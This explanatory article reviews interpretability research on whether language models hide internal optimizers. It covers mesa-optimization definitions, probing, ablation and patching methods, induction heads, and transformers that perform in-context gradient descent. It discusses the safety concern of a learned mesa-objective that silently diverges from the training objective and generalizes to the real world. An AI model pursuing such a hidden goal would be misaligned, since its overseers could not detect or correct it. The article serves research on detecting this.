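# What interpretability research before 2023 showed about hidden optimizers in language models

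## Hidden optimizers and the methods used to look for them

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). Developers train it on a large body of human writing, adjusting its weights, the numbers that fix how it computes, until its probabilities fit that writing well. They never give it a goal. The resulting next-token predictor might still contain an agent, even though it looks like a tool, because training selects for good predictions and leaves open how the network arrives at them. People who write have plans and aims, and one way to predict what they will write next is to do some planning. By the end of 2022, some AI safety researchers feared that such a network might contain an optimizer with aims of its own, while others thought this unlikely. Mechanistic interpretability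 offered a way to check, by trying to work out which algorithm a network runs from its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes on a particular input.

### What counts as an optimizer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the terms for discussing this concern in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of candidates, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". What the system achieves does not affect whether it counts as an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the search was done by the person who designed it and the cap itself runs none.

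By this definition, the training process is itself an optimizer. Gradient descent, the usual method, searches the space of possible networks by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the prediction error. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and its criterion the base objective. The trained network may only apply rules of thumb. If it runs a search of its own, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta", meaning below instead of above), and the criterion it searches by is the mesa-objective. The term refers to the whole network, considered as an algorithm, not to a smaller agent inside it.

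The mesa-objective is whatever goal happened to produce good scores in training, not one a programmer wrote down, and it can differ from the base objective without anyone noticing. Suppose that during training a button always switches on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else does, and the reward depends on the lamp. A system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight will behave identically. To find out which one training produced, researchers must either inspect the system's internals or wait for a case where the button fails to light the lamp or something else lights it.

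Why would training produce a searcher at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The base optimizer has P bits to spend, and the task consists of N situations that each need a completely different policy. To get a network that can do x bits of searching for itself in each situation, the base optimizer must spend f(x) bits. It spreads the rest over all N situations, so each situation receives

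(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. One more bit of run-time search adds a full bit to every situation and costs the marginal price of that bit divided by N. More run-time search therefore pays for as long as the marginal price stays below N, and the more varied the task, the further that goes. Human text is very varied. Hubinger and colleagues add a consideration that bears directly on text, though they wrote mostly with reinforcement learning (training by reward) in mind: to predict people, a network might need to run something like human judgment, complete with motives for choosing one thing over another, and it could then reuse that machinery.

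The toy model deserves little weight. The paper calls several of the model's simplifications questionable, and the assumption of completely different policies is false for text, because grammar and common knowledge carry over from one document to the next. The paper also notes that limits on running time favour ready-made heuristics over run-time search, as does the fact that developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it once.

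Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives a rival definition based on behaviour. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies weakly, and so does a tree, which grows back after someone cuts a branch off. Flint also gives the example of a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate mid-run, it still converges on the right answer, whereas most software would not recover from such a change. The definition applies to the system as a whole and doesn't require any part of it to represent an objective.

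The two definitions agree on image classifiers. Hubinger and colleagues say that training optimizes such a network for low error, but that the network does not, in general, optimize anything itself. Flint counts a network that identifies faces as an AI system but not an optimizing system.

Chess shows how Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer differs from Flint's. A conventional chess program generates possible moves, works out replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score, so it is an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Flint does not discuss chess, but the program, the board and a weaker opponent together meet his definition, because the system tends towards positions in which the program has won, from many starting positions and despite the opponent's efforts. If the program were replaced with an enormous table that lists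 a good move for every position, the system would still meet Flint's definition, because the play would look the same. The table would not be an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it stores a separate answer for every input and does no searching.

The 2019 definition is more useful for studying hidden optimizers, since evidence from inside a network can in principle show whether the network meets it. But Flint's essay gives interpretability researchers a reason for caution. A person who works to make money could not do so without a liver, yet it makes little sense to ask whether the liver is the optimizer. Similarly, even if a network fails at some task without a particular component, that component may not do any optimizing. Flint concludes that the question "is X an optimizer?" will not always have an answer.

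Both definitions are open to dispute. A review published with Flint's essay objects that the essay's definition restates the idea of an attractor from dynamical systems theory and leaves out learning. It argues that an agent, unlike a ball in a valley, can steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. They also say that they only assume that search comes with coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

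### One sentence through a transformer

The language models in question are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this type of network in a form suited to analyzing its parts. Suppose the input is "The Colosseum is in" and each word is one token (real software may split "Colosseum" into several). One run of the network from this input to a set of predictions is called a forward pass.

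The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer in turn reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so the stream works as a shared memory that lets early layers pass information to late ones.

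Attention layers alternate with MLP layers. Each attention layer contains heads that move information from earlier positions to the current one. A head computes separately how much to take from each position and what to copy. At the position of "in", for example, a head might draw mostly on "Colosseum" and add part of what it finds there to the stream at "in". An MLP layer processes each position separately, and might turn a vector that encodes a particular landmart into one that favours a particular city. Experiments are needed to establish which components actually do this in a given model. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at "in" into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, and turns the scores into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "Rome" gets a high score. A transformer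 with no layers could learn only which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack".

The number of layers is fixed; GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, has 96. A forward pass goes through each layer once, so it can't loop until it finds a good answer. A search within one pass would have to be shallow or consider many candidates in parallel. This limits how large x can be in the toy model. The limit is less strict when the model writes at length, because the software picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again, which lets a computation continue through the text.

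### Reading, probing, removing and replacing

Researchers have four main ways of finding out what goes on in such a pass. The most direct is to read the weights, as Elhage and colleagues did for very small transformers without MLP layers. In a one-layer model, they multiplied out the matrices along each path from input to output. The resulting tables show which next tokens a head makes more likely, given an earlier token and the current one. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, meaning that they made a token they attended to more likely to come next. The tables also revealed mistakes. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay", because it stores where to attend and what to predict as separate factors.

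The weights are the same for every input, so a finding based on them also covers inputs that nobody has tried. This is a great advantage over the other methods. The drawback is that a single expanded table has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues had much less success with MLP layers, and said they were a very long way from fully reverse engineering large models.

Probes scale better. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. If it does well on new examples, the activations carry information about the property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the limits of what such a result shows. One limit is that accuracy alone means little, because probes can extract a surprising amount even from networks with random weights, and a powerful probe can memorize its training examples instead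 of reading anything from the network. Among the remedies the paper discusses is Hewitt and Liang's, which is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. Simple linear probes tend to keep a large margin under this test, unlike more complex probes.

Even with better controls, probing has a major weakness. The researcher trains the probe after the network is finished and separately from the network's own task, so a successful probe shows that information can be extracted but not that the network uses it. In one study that Belinkov describes, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on data in which a property could not help with the task, and probes could still recover the property. Direct tests of use have had mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's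 activations, and the model got better at matching verbs to subjects, so the probe had found something the model relied on. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and found that removing an easily probed property could make little difference to the model's predictions. These results suggest that whether a model uses a property varies from case to case, and that a probe alone cannot determine it.

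The researcher also has to choose the property in advance and supply labelled examples of it. This is easy for nouns but harder in a search for optimizers, because to label a plan that a network is evaluating, someone would first have to say what the plan is for.

Finding out what a network uses requires interfering with it. Ablation removes a component, usually by overwriting its output with zeros or its average value, and measures what the model can no longer do. A collapse in performance is evidence that the component mattered. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, cautions that any such intervention can push the network into a state unlike any in normal operation. A breakdown in that state is uninformative about the circuit, the set of components and connections that together carry out the computation being studied.

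A small effect from ablation can also be misleading. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". When researchers ablate the heads that supply the name, backup heads that normally do little take over. In one study, the backups compensated for about 70% of the loss, so ablation would show less than a third of the original heads' contribution.

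Activation patching is a more controlled intervention than deleting an activation. The researcher replaces the activation with the corresponding one from a different run. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these techniques for non-experts, gives an example with three runs. The first has the input "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the second has "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with the activation at one layer and position taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that swapping in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model represents the language, but not the components that recall the city.

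Patching between two prompts cannot detect anything the prompts have in common. Patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden finds the components that distinguish the two leaders, but misses those that determine that the answer should be a country. Similarly, if a network ran the same search procedure on both prompts, patching could reveal how the contents of the search differed but miss the procedure itself.

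Heimersheim and Nanda show that a component can matter even when replacing its activations leaves the output unchanged, whereas *PatchLens* takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was somewhere else. If the right answer requires both components A and B, copying A alone from a good run into a run on a spoiled prompt does not help, because B is still spoiled, but copying a spoiled A into a good run breaks the answer. If either component is enough by itself, restoring A repairs the answer and spoiling A does no harm. Copying good activations into a bad run therefore tests whether they are sufficient, and copying bad activations into a good run tests whether the model needs them. A researcher who runs only one of these experiments can miss part of the circuit.

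*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that conclusions can change substantially depending on how researchers corrupt the prompt and measure success. Every patching result also holds only for the kind of prompt tested, so a mechanism that runs only on difficult or unusual inputs would not show up in a study of prompts about landmarks.

### Four questions for every case

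The studies of language models before 2023 found many things inside them, and it is easy to slide from "the model represents the board" or "the model looks ahead" to "the model wants something". Four questions keep the steps apart:

1. Is the information present in the activations?
2. Does the model use it to produce its output?
3. Does the model generate alternatives and compare them?
4. Does it score them by a standing objective, meaning a criterion that it carries from one context to another, as opposed to one that the prompt supplies?

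A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. A chess program could store its opponent's rating in memory but never use it to choose a move. A probe would read the rating perfectly, yet overwriting it would not change any of the program's moves.

Any program must use the position of the pieces to play, including the lookup table, which never compares two moves. If researchers copy the position from one game into the table's memory during another, the table will play a different move, just as a searching program would. Patching can therefore give convincing evidence that a system holds the right information in the right place and that this information affects its output, even when the system considers no alternatives.

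Another chess program might generate moves and rank them by a criterion that the user types in before each game, such as winning, losing as fast as possible, or getting the queens off the board. This is search, and once the criterion is in memory the program arguably meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, but it has no aim that outlasts the game. A language model that continues a story about a schemer might be in this position, working out what a schemer would do only until the story ends. An ordinary chess engine, by contrast, has a built-in evaluation function that ranks positions by the chances of winning in every game.

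The evidence gets harder to obtain at each step. Probes can show that information is present, and ablation and patching can show that the model uses it. To show that a model compares options, a researcher would have to find several candidates in the activations and show that changing one candidate's score changes which one the model picks. Researchers also have no agreed account of what search inside a network should look like. To show a standing objective, they would have to find the same criterion at work in contexts that have little else in common, which is impossible with an experiment on a single pair of prompts.

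A system is not necessarily dangerous even if the answer to all four questions is yes. The answers are all yes for an ordinary chess engine, but its objective concerns only the chessboard. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world.

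## Induction heads and in-context learning

A language model predicts text better when it has more context. If a prompt lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will probably continue in French, although its weights have not changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. By 2022 it was one of the more concrete reasons to suspect a hidden optimizer, since a network that gets better at a task while it runs might be running its own learning algorithm. In small models, though, most of the effect comes from a much simpler mechanism, in which a pair of attention heads finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

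### The circuit, step by step

Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in 2021, in a two-layer transformer without MLP layers, and named the second of its two heads an induction head. One of their test texts was the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the name "Dursleys" keeps coming back. Suppose "The Dursleys" has already appeared once and the model has now read "The D". The phrase consists of four tokens, "The", "D", "urs" and "leys", so the right prediction is "urs". The circuit gets there as follows:

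1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the position just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of the first "urs" now carries a mark, which amounts to "the token before this one was D".
2. In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token, "D", with the marks at all earlier positions. The mark at the first "urs" matches, so the head attends there.
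3. The head copies the token it finds at that position, which raises the logit of "urs".

Once "urs" is in place, the same steps produce "leys", and in this way the circuit can repeat a long passage token by token.

More exactly, an attention head computes a query vector at the current position i and a key vector at each position j that it can attend to. The dot product of the query with a key gives that position's score, and the head turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Write t(j) for the token at position j. In the first layer, the key at j can reflect only t(j) and the position itself. The previous-token head moves this information along by one place, so the induction head's key at j reflects t(j − 1) instead. The score is therefore high wherever

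t(j − 1) = t(i),

and the head then raises the logit of t(j). Finding the position is called prefix matching, and raising the logit of the token there is called copying. The token "urs" has almost no influence on whether the head attends to it, because that depends on the "D" before it, but "urs" is what the head copies.

A standard one-layer model cannot do this, because the position of "urs" holds no information about "D" until an earlier layer puts it there. The cruder copying heads that Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer models raise the probability of a token that has already appeared if, according to statistics learned in training, it could plausibly follow the current one. An induction head doesn't need these statistics, because it uses what followed the current token earlier in the same text. If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to a marker at the start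 of the text and does nothing.

Elhage and colleagues tested induction heads on a sequence of randomly chosen tokens, repeated three times, so that nothing the model had learned about English could help. The heads still attended to the right places. The weights were consistent with this behaviour. When the researchers multiplied out the relevant matrices, the induction heads stood out from the rest because they both matched a token with itself and copied whatever they attended to.

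The three steps are a simplification even for a two-layer model. Elhage and colleagues later reported that a software bug had hidden some of the connections between heads, and that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a safety research organization, measured how much the simple account leaves out in similar two-layer models. He replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealized one and measured how much this recovered of the performance lost when the head is removed. For the previous-token head, attending exactly one token back recovered 99%. For the induction head, the matching rule recovered about 65% and a rule that matches the last two tokens instead of one added another 10%, which left about a quarter unexplained.

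### An abrupt change early in training

A circuit in a two-layer toy model might not explain much about the models people use. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) hypothesized in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size, but called their evidence preliminary and indirect. They followed 34 models through training. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and the others were conventional language models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters (weights).

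"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by its behavior, because the researchers could not read the circuit off the weights of the larger models. A head qualifies if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's logit. Heads with different wiring can pass this test. The researchers saw signs of one such version in GPT-2, where the first head passes on the position of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction head attends one place after it.

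"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) measured in-context learning, without choosing a particular task, by how much lower the model's average loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The loss at a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. Early in training the difference was below 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there until the end. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

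Induction heads formed in the same period of training. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. In all the other models, the change was large enough to show up as a bump in the overall training curve, the only stretch where progress sped up instead of slowing down. Some of the small models were also trained on a separate dataset of books alone, and they went through the same change.

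In the Harry Potter passage, the models predicted "leys" in "The Dursleys" much better after the change, but they got worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter". Both earlier instances of "Mrs" in the passage come before "Dursley", so the models now predicted "D", even though the sentence just before ends with "the Potters". Copying what followed a word last time helps on average because names tend to recur, but here it gives the wrong answer. Olsson and colleagues present the passage as an illustration, not as systematic evidence. A model that compared possible continuations could also have made this mistake, but it is exactly the mistake one would expect from copying.

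### Interventions in small models

Two things can appear at the same moment in training without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to see whether in-context learning would follow. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix the key at a position with the key from the position before:

new key at j = s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j − 1)

The model learns a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head during training. With a low s, a head gets the shifted information that a previous-token head would normally supply, so a single layer is enough for induction. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models with this modification should go through the abrupt change, and they did. Two-layer models with the modification went through it earlier than ordinary two-layer models.

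This is good evidence that one-layer models were missing the ability to look one token back. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but caution that larger models may also have other mechanisms.

Their strongest evidence comes from ablation. They removed attention heads from the small models one at a time, at many points in training, performing more than 50,000 ablations in total. In the models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads, from the start of the abrupt change to the end of training. Removing any one of most of the other heads increased the in-context learning score. The researchers' explanation is that some tokens can be predicted both from general knowledge and from the context, so when an ablation impairs prediction from general knowledge, the context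 has more left to contribute.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" ablates heads by running the model once, recording where every head attends, and then removing one head's output while holding all the attention patterns fixed. In a model without MLP layers, the heads' contributions then nearly add up, so the effect of removing a head is a fair measure of what it contributes. But because the patterns are frozen, an induction head keeps attending to the right place even when the previous-token head is gone. The method therefore captures the contribution of the induction head, which does the copying, but mostly misses that of the previous-token head, which made the match possible.

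Ablating one component can cause others to compensate or disrupt the model in unintended ways, and MLP layers add to these problems, making the results harder to interpret. In one six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head changed the score in the opposite direction from removing the others. Olsson and colleagues treat the ablations as conclusive about the main mechanism only in small models without MLP layers, and as suggestive in small models with them.

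### Correlation and examples in large models

The researchers had no ablations for their full-scale models, partly because of the cost. They estimate that the cost of ablating every head grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so a model ten times as large needs about 21 times as much computation. For these models they had to rely mainly on timing, and they rated their own evidence accordingly:

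| Models | Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Induction heads contribute most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, without MLP layers | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLP layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Full-scale, up to 13 billion parameters | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The evidence from timing is weaker in the large models than in the small ones. The researchers had 200 snapshots of each small model during training but only 14 or 15 of each large one, so changes that happened at different times could look simultaneous. The changes might also have a common cause. Perhaps models first learn in this window to make heads in different layers work together, which would produce induction heads and several other mechanisms at once. Larger models have more heads, which leaves more room for these other mechanisms, and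 together they might contribute more to in-context learning than induction does.

The score also hardly varies with model size. After the abrupt change, a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters both predict the 500th token about 0.4 nats better than the 50th. The large model predicts better throughout, but most of its advantage appears within the first ten tokens of a text, so the score leaves out much of what makes large models better. The score could also stay constant while the mechanism behind it changes, so Olsson and colleagues consider their case stronger for the moment of the abrupt change than for the end of training.

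The researchers did find that induction heads in the largest model can do more than repeat text. One helps to translate. When a prompt contains the same sentence in English, French and German, this head attends from each point in the later versions to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next, even where the word order differs. It also copies random sequences, so it meets the definition of an induction head, although its copying score is low (0.20, against 0.89 for a head that mostly repeats text verbatim). The researchers suspect that later layers process its output further.

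Another head handled an invented classification task. Each line of the prompt had two words and a label: 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. To label a new line such as "July lion", the head should attend to earlier lines with a month and an animal, even if they share neither word with it, and skip lines such as "yellow lion", which share a word but belong to another category. On a range of similar problems, the head put about 65% of its attention on lines of the right category. The lines were drawn at random from the four categories, so evenly spread attention would have put about 25% there.

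Olsson and colleagues describe this as the same algorithm with a looser match. The head finds something similar to A, rather than an exact earlier A, and makes something similar to what followed it more likely. This resembles nearest-neighbour prediction, a statistical method that predicts a new case from the most similar past case. If earlier layers give "temple" in English and "Tempel" in German similar representations, a matching rule will treat them as nearly the same token. The idea is plausible, but the researchers could not trace the mechanism in a model of this size, and they had examples from too few heads to establish how much of the model's in-context learning works this way.

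### What the absence of mesa-optimizers was worth

In their discussion of safety, Olsson and colleagues mention the concern that in-context learning might really be mesa-optimization. They write that their work suggests induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning, "at least in small models", and that they "did not observe any evidence of mesa-optimizers".

The small models improve within a prompt by looking up earlier text, which doesn't require an internal learning algorithm. In-context learning by itself is therefore poor evidence that a language model contains a hidden optimizer.

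The models could still contain an optimizer, because a simple mechanism can account for most of an average while a different mechanism matters only occasionally. Suppose a model had another process that ran on one token in a thousand and made the right token ten times as probable there. It would reduce the loss on those tokens by 2.3 nats, but the average loss by only 0.0023 nats, about 0.6% of the 0.4 nats that Olsson and colleagues were trying to explain. Neither the training curve nor the in-context learning score would reveal it. The researchers make a similar point, noting that many of the behaviours people find interesting in language models, such as arithmetic, would be microscopic on the loss curve.

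The experiments were also not designed to detect search. They measured prefix matching and copying in each head, and how much each head contributed to average loss. A head that helped compare plans would have looked like any other head with a small effect in the ablation data. The causal evidence comes from models with at most six layers, which leaves little room for search within one forward pass. If training produces mesa-optimizers at all, these models are among the least likely to contain them.

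A model could use both induction heads and an internal optimizer for in-context learning. Some later researchers have argued that part of the induction-head circuit prepares data for such an optimizer.

### Later tests

By 2025, researchers could run ablations in ordinary pretrained models larger than those Olsson and colleagues had ablated. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on sequences that plain induction cannot predict. They built the sequences from blocks that contain the same tokens in different orders. With the blocks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", the token "c" leads to "a" in the second block and to "b" in the third, so a head that attends equally to everything that has followed "c" can't predict which comes next. In a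 harder version, the blocks themselves formed larger repeating patterns.

All three models learned to predict the sequences accurately from the prompt alone. The researchers then set the output of every induction head to zero. The two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse, though still better than chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect, so the drop was not simply due to the number of heads removed.

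Some of these induction heads did more than the basic circuit allows. In early layers, the heads attended to any token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In later layers, some learned over the course of the prompt to attend only to tokens from the right kind of block. The same difference appeared in English. One text mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate bridge, and ends "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". A late head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early head attended to both about equally.

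To find out how an induction head picks the right block, Saanum and colleagues trained probes on the output of each attention head to predict whether the current block was of the same type as the previous one. For several heads, the probes were right more than 90% of the time. To test whether the model uses this information, they removed one of these heads, which always attends one token back. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for the right block. The removed head therefore seems to pass on information about the wider context, in addition to marking each position with the token before it, which is its only role in the simple account.

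The Qwen2.5 results fill part of the gap that Olsson and colleagues left. The interventions show that pretrained models with billions of parameters depend on induction heads to predict repeating patterns. But the sequences contain only repeating patterns, where induction heads should matter most. For the English example, the researchers measured where the heads attended and did not report removing them. The results therefore don't show how much in-context learning on ordinary text depends on induction.

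Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025) found evidence that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for some tasks. The output of function-vector heads encodes the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compared the two kinds of heads in 12 language models. Its ablations showed that the models' ability to perform tasks from a few examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in the larger models.

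This is consistent with the 2022 ablations, which used small models and a different measure. The 2022 score averages over all kinds of text, and ordinary text gets easier to predict as it goes on in large part because names and phrases recur. Performing a task from examples is a narrower skill. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads and change during training. Olsson and colleagues had warned that their constant score could hide this kind of change. Encoding a task is not optimization, so these heads are not evidence of a mesa-optimizer. But they are a case of a second mechanism that mattered a great deal for one ability while induction seemed to explain the average.

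Later papers sometimes omit the original qualifications. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) write that Olsson and colleagues traced the majority of transformers' in-context learning to induction heads, without mentioning that the evidence for large models was correlational. Muşat and colleagues studied how the circuit forms by training a simplified two-layer transformer on lists of paired items and labels, where the model has to recall the label of one item. They proved that, under idealized conditions, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is.

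In their experiments, only three of these mattered. One made each label's position attend to the item before it, one made the queried item attend to the matching label, and one made the model output that label. A model that could adjust only these three numbers learned the task in much the same way, and slightly faster. So when a task rewards recall from the prompt, gradient descent can reach a lookup rule by adjusting very few numbers. But Muşat and colleagues chose a task that a lookup rule solves completely, so their result doesn't show what training finds when lookup is not enough.

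### Does an induction head search?

The first two of the four questions from the previous section have clear answers for this circuit. Information about earlier tokens is present where the induction head needs it, and the model uses that information. The evidence that the model uses it is causal in the small models and, for repeating patterns, in the Qwen2.5 models.

The third question, whether the model generates alternatives and compares them, is harder to answer. Olsson and colleagues describe induction heads as searching the context, which is true in a loose sense, since the head scores every earlier position by how well it matches and attends most to the best match. But every attention head scores positions and favours some over others. If that were enough, every transformer would contain an optimizer by construction, and the question would no longer distinguish one network from another.

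The induction head's score also doesn't fit a search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it reflects how similar an earlier situation was to the present one, not how good the resulting output would be. In the "Mrs Potter" example, the head finds the earlier instances of "Mrs" and promotes what followed them, without judging whether "Dursley" or "Potter" fits the sentence better. In the chess comparison, it is more like a player who looks up what someone did the last time this position arose than one who works out the consequences of several moves.

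The fourth question is whether there is a standing objective. The matching rule resembles one in that it is built into the weights and so stays the same in every context. But the rule only determines where the head attends, and it does not rank outcomes. What the head promotes depends entirely on the text in the context, so the same head will help to continue a threat or an apology if either has appeared before.

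## Transformers that perform gradient descent on examples in the prompt

An induction head makes the model more likely to predict whatever followed similar text earlier in the prompt. This is little help when the prompt gives the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and the model must predict the partner of 3. Any weighted average of the earlier answers falls between 2 and 4, but the rule behind the pairs, doubling, gives 6. A network that has never seen the rule before has to infer it from the examples to get 6.

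In 2022, three groups trained transformers on numerical problems, without any text, and studied which algorithm the networks had learned. Some of the results suggested that the networks ran gradient descent on the examples in the prompt during the forward pass, while their own weights stayed fixed. This was the main evidence before 2023 that a transformer can contain an optimizer.

### What the outputs show

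Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters from scratch. Each prompt listed inputs and outputs of a random function, and the network had to predict each output from the pairs before it. In the main experiment the functions were linear, f(x) = w · x, where x is a list of 20 numbers and w a list of 20 weights that the researchers randomly chose for each prompt.

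The standard method for this problem is least squares, which picks the w with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Its predictions are exact once it has 20 examples. The transformer came close, with an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. It could not have done this by recalling weight vectors from training, because even the best of the 32 million random vectors used in training would leave an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt. It wasn't looking up the nearest example either, because it still did well when the example inputs all shared one pattern of plus and minus signs and the query had another.

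Similar outputs don't show that a transformer is running a particular algorithm, though. Garg and colleagues also trained a transformer on functions computed by small neural networks. After 100 examples, it had an error of 0.17, the same as a small network trained on those examples with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. On random decision trees, a transformer reached an error of 0.12, while XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program, reached 0.62, so the researchers had no known algorithm to match it with there. They left open how far large language models do anything of this kind.

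Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared a transformer's predictions with those of several learning algorithms on problems where the algorithms give different answers. With inputs of eight numbers and fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly, and different algorithms choose different ones. A 16-layer transformer consistently matched least squares, which chooses the smallest weight vector that fits. It matched a single step of gradient descent much less closely. When the researchers added noise to the examples, the transformer's predictions matched ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The best-fitting penalty was the one that Bayesian statistics prescribes for that amount of noise.

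The method that the networks matched best changed with depth. One-layer networks matched one gradient step better than the other methods, but not closely. Networks with two to four layers behaved most like ridge regression, and those with eight or more like least squares. These results do not show that the deep networks ran plain gradient descent, because the least-squares solution can be computed with an exact formula or with enough gradient steps, and the outputs look the same either way.

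### Decoding the fitted weights

If a network fits a w to the examples, its activations may contain that w. Akyürek and colleagues trained probes to look for it in a transformer that solved problems with inputs of four numbers. They also looked for the moment vector, the sum of each input multiplied by its output, which a program would need in order to compute w. The probes could recover the moment vector from about layer 7 and the fitted w from about layer 12, the order one would expect. As a control, the researchers trained a transformer on problems where w never changed, so it had nothing to learn from the prompt. Probes recovered the moment vector much less well from that network.

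This is better evidence than matching outputs because it concerns intermediate results. However, the exact formula for least squares also uses the moment vector, so finding that vector doesn't distinguish gradient descent from the exact solution. The probes that worked best were small neural networks rather than linear probes, and a more powerful probe can do more of the computation itself. Decoding w also doesn't show that the network uses it. The researchers call this part of their evidence preliminary.

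### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, a paper that first appeared in December 2022, went further and compared a trained network's weights with weights they had worked out by hand. Their construction is short enough to derive here.

Suppose the prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a query x_q. For a linear model with weights w, half the average squared error on the pairs is

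L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)².

Its gradient is (1/N) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. At w = 0 this equals −(1/N) Σ yᵢ xᵢ, so one step of gradient descent at learning rate η gives

w = (η/N) Σ yᵢ xᵢ,

and the prediction for the query is

w · x_q = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q).

In an ordinary transformer, an operation called softmax turns a head's scores, the dot products of query and keys, into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the positions' value vectors, which hold what it copies from each, in those proportions. Linear attention skips the softmax and uses the scores as they are. Now let each pair occupy a single token, and choose the head's weights so that the query vector is x_q, the key at position i is xᵢ, the value there is yᵢ, and the output is scaled by η/N. The head then outputs

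(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q),

which is the same expression.

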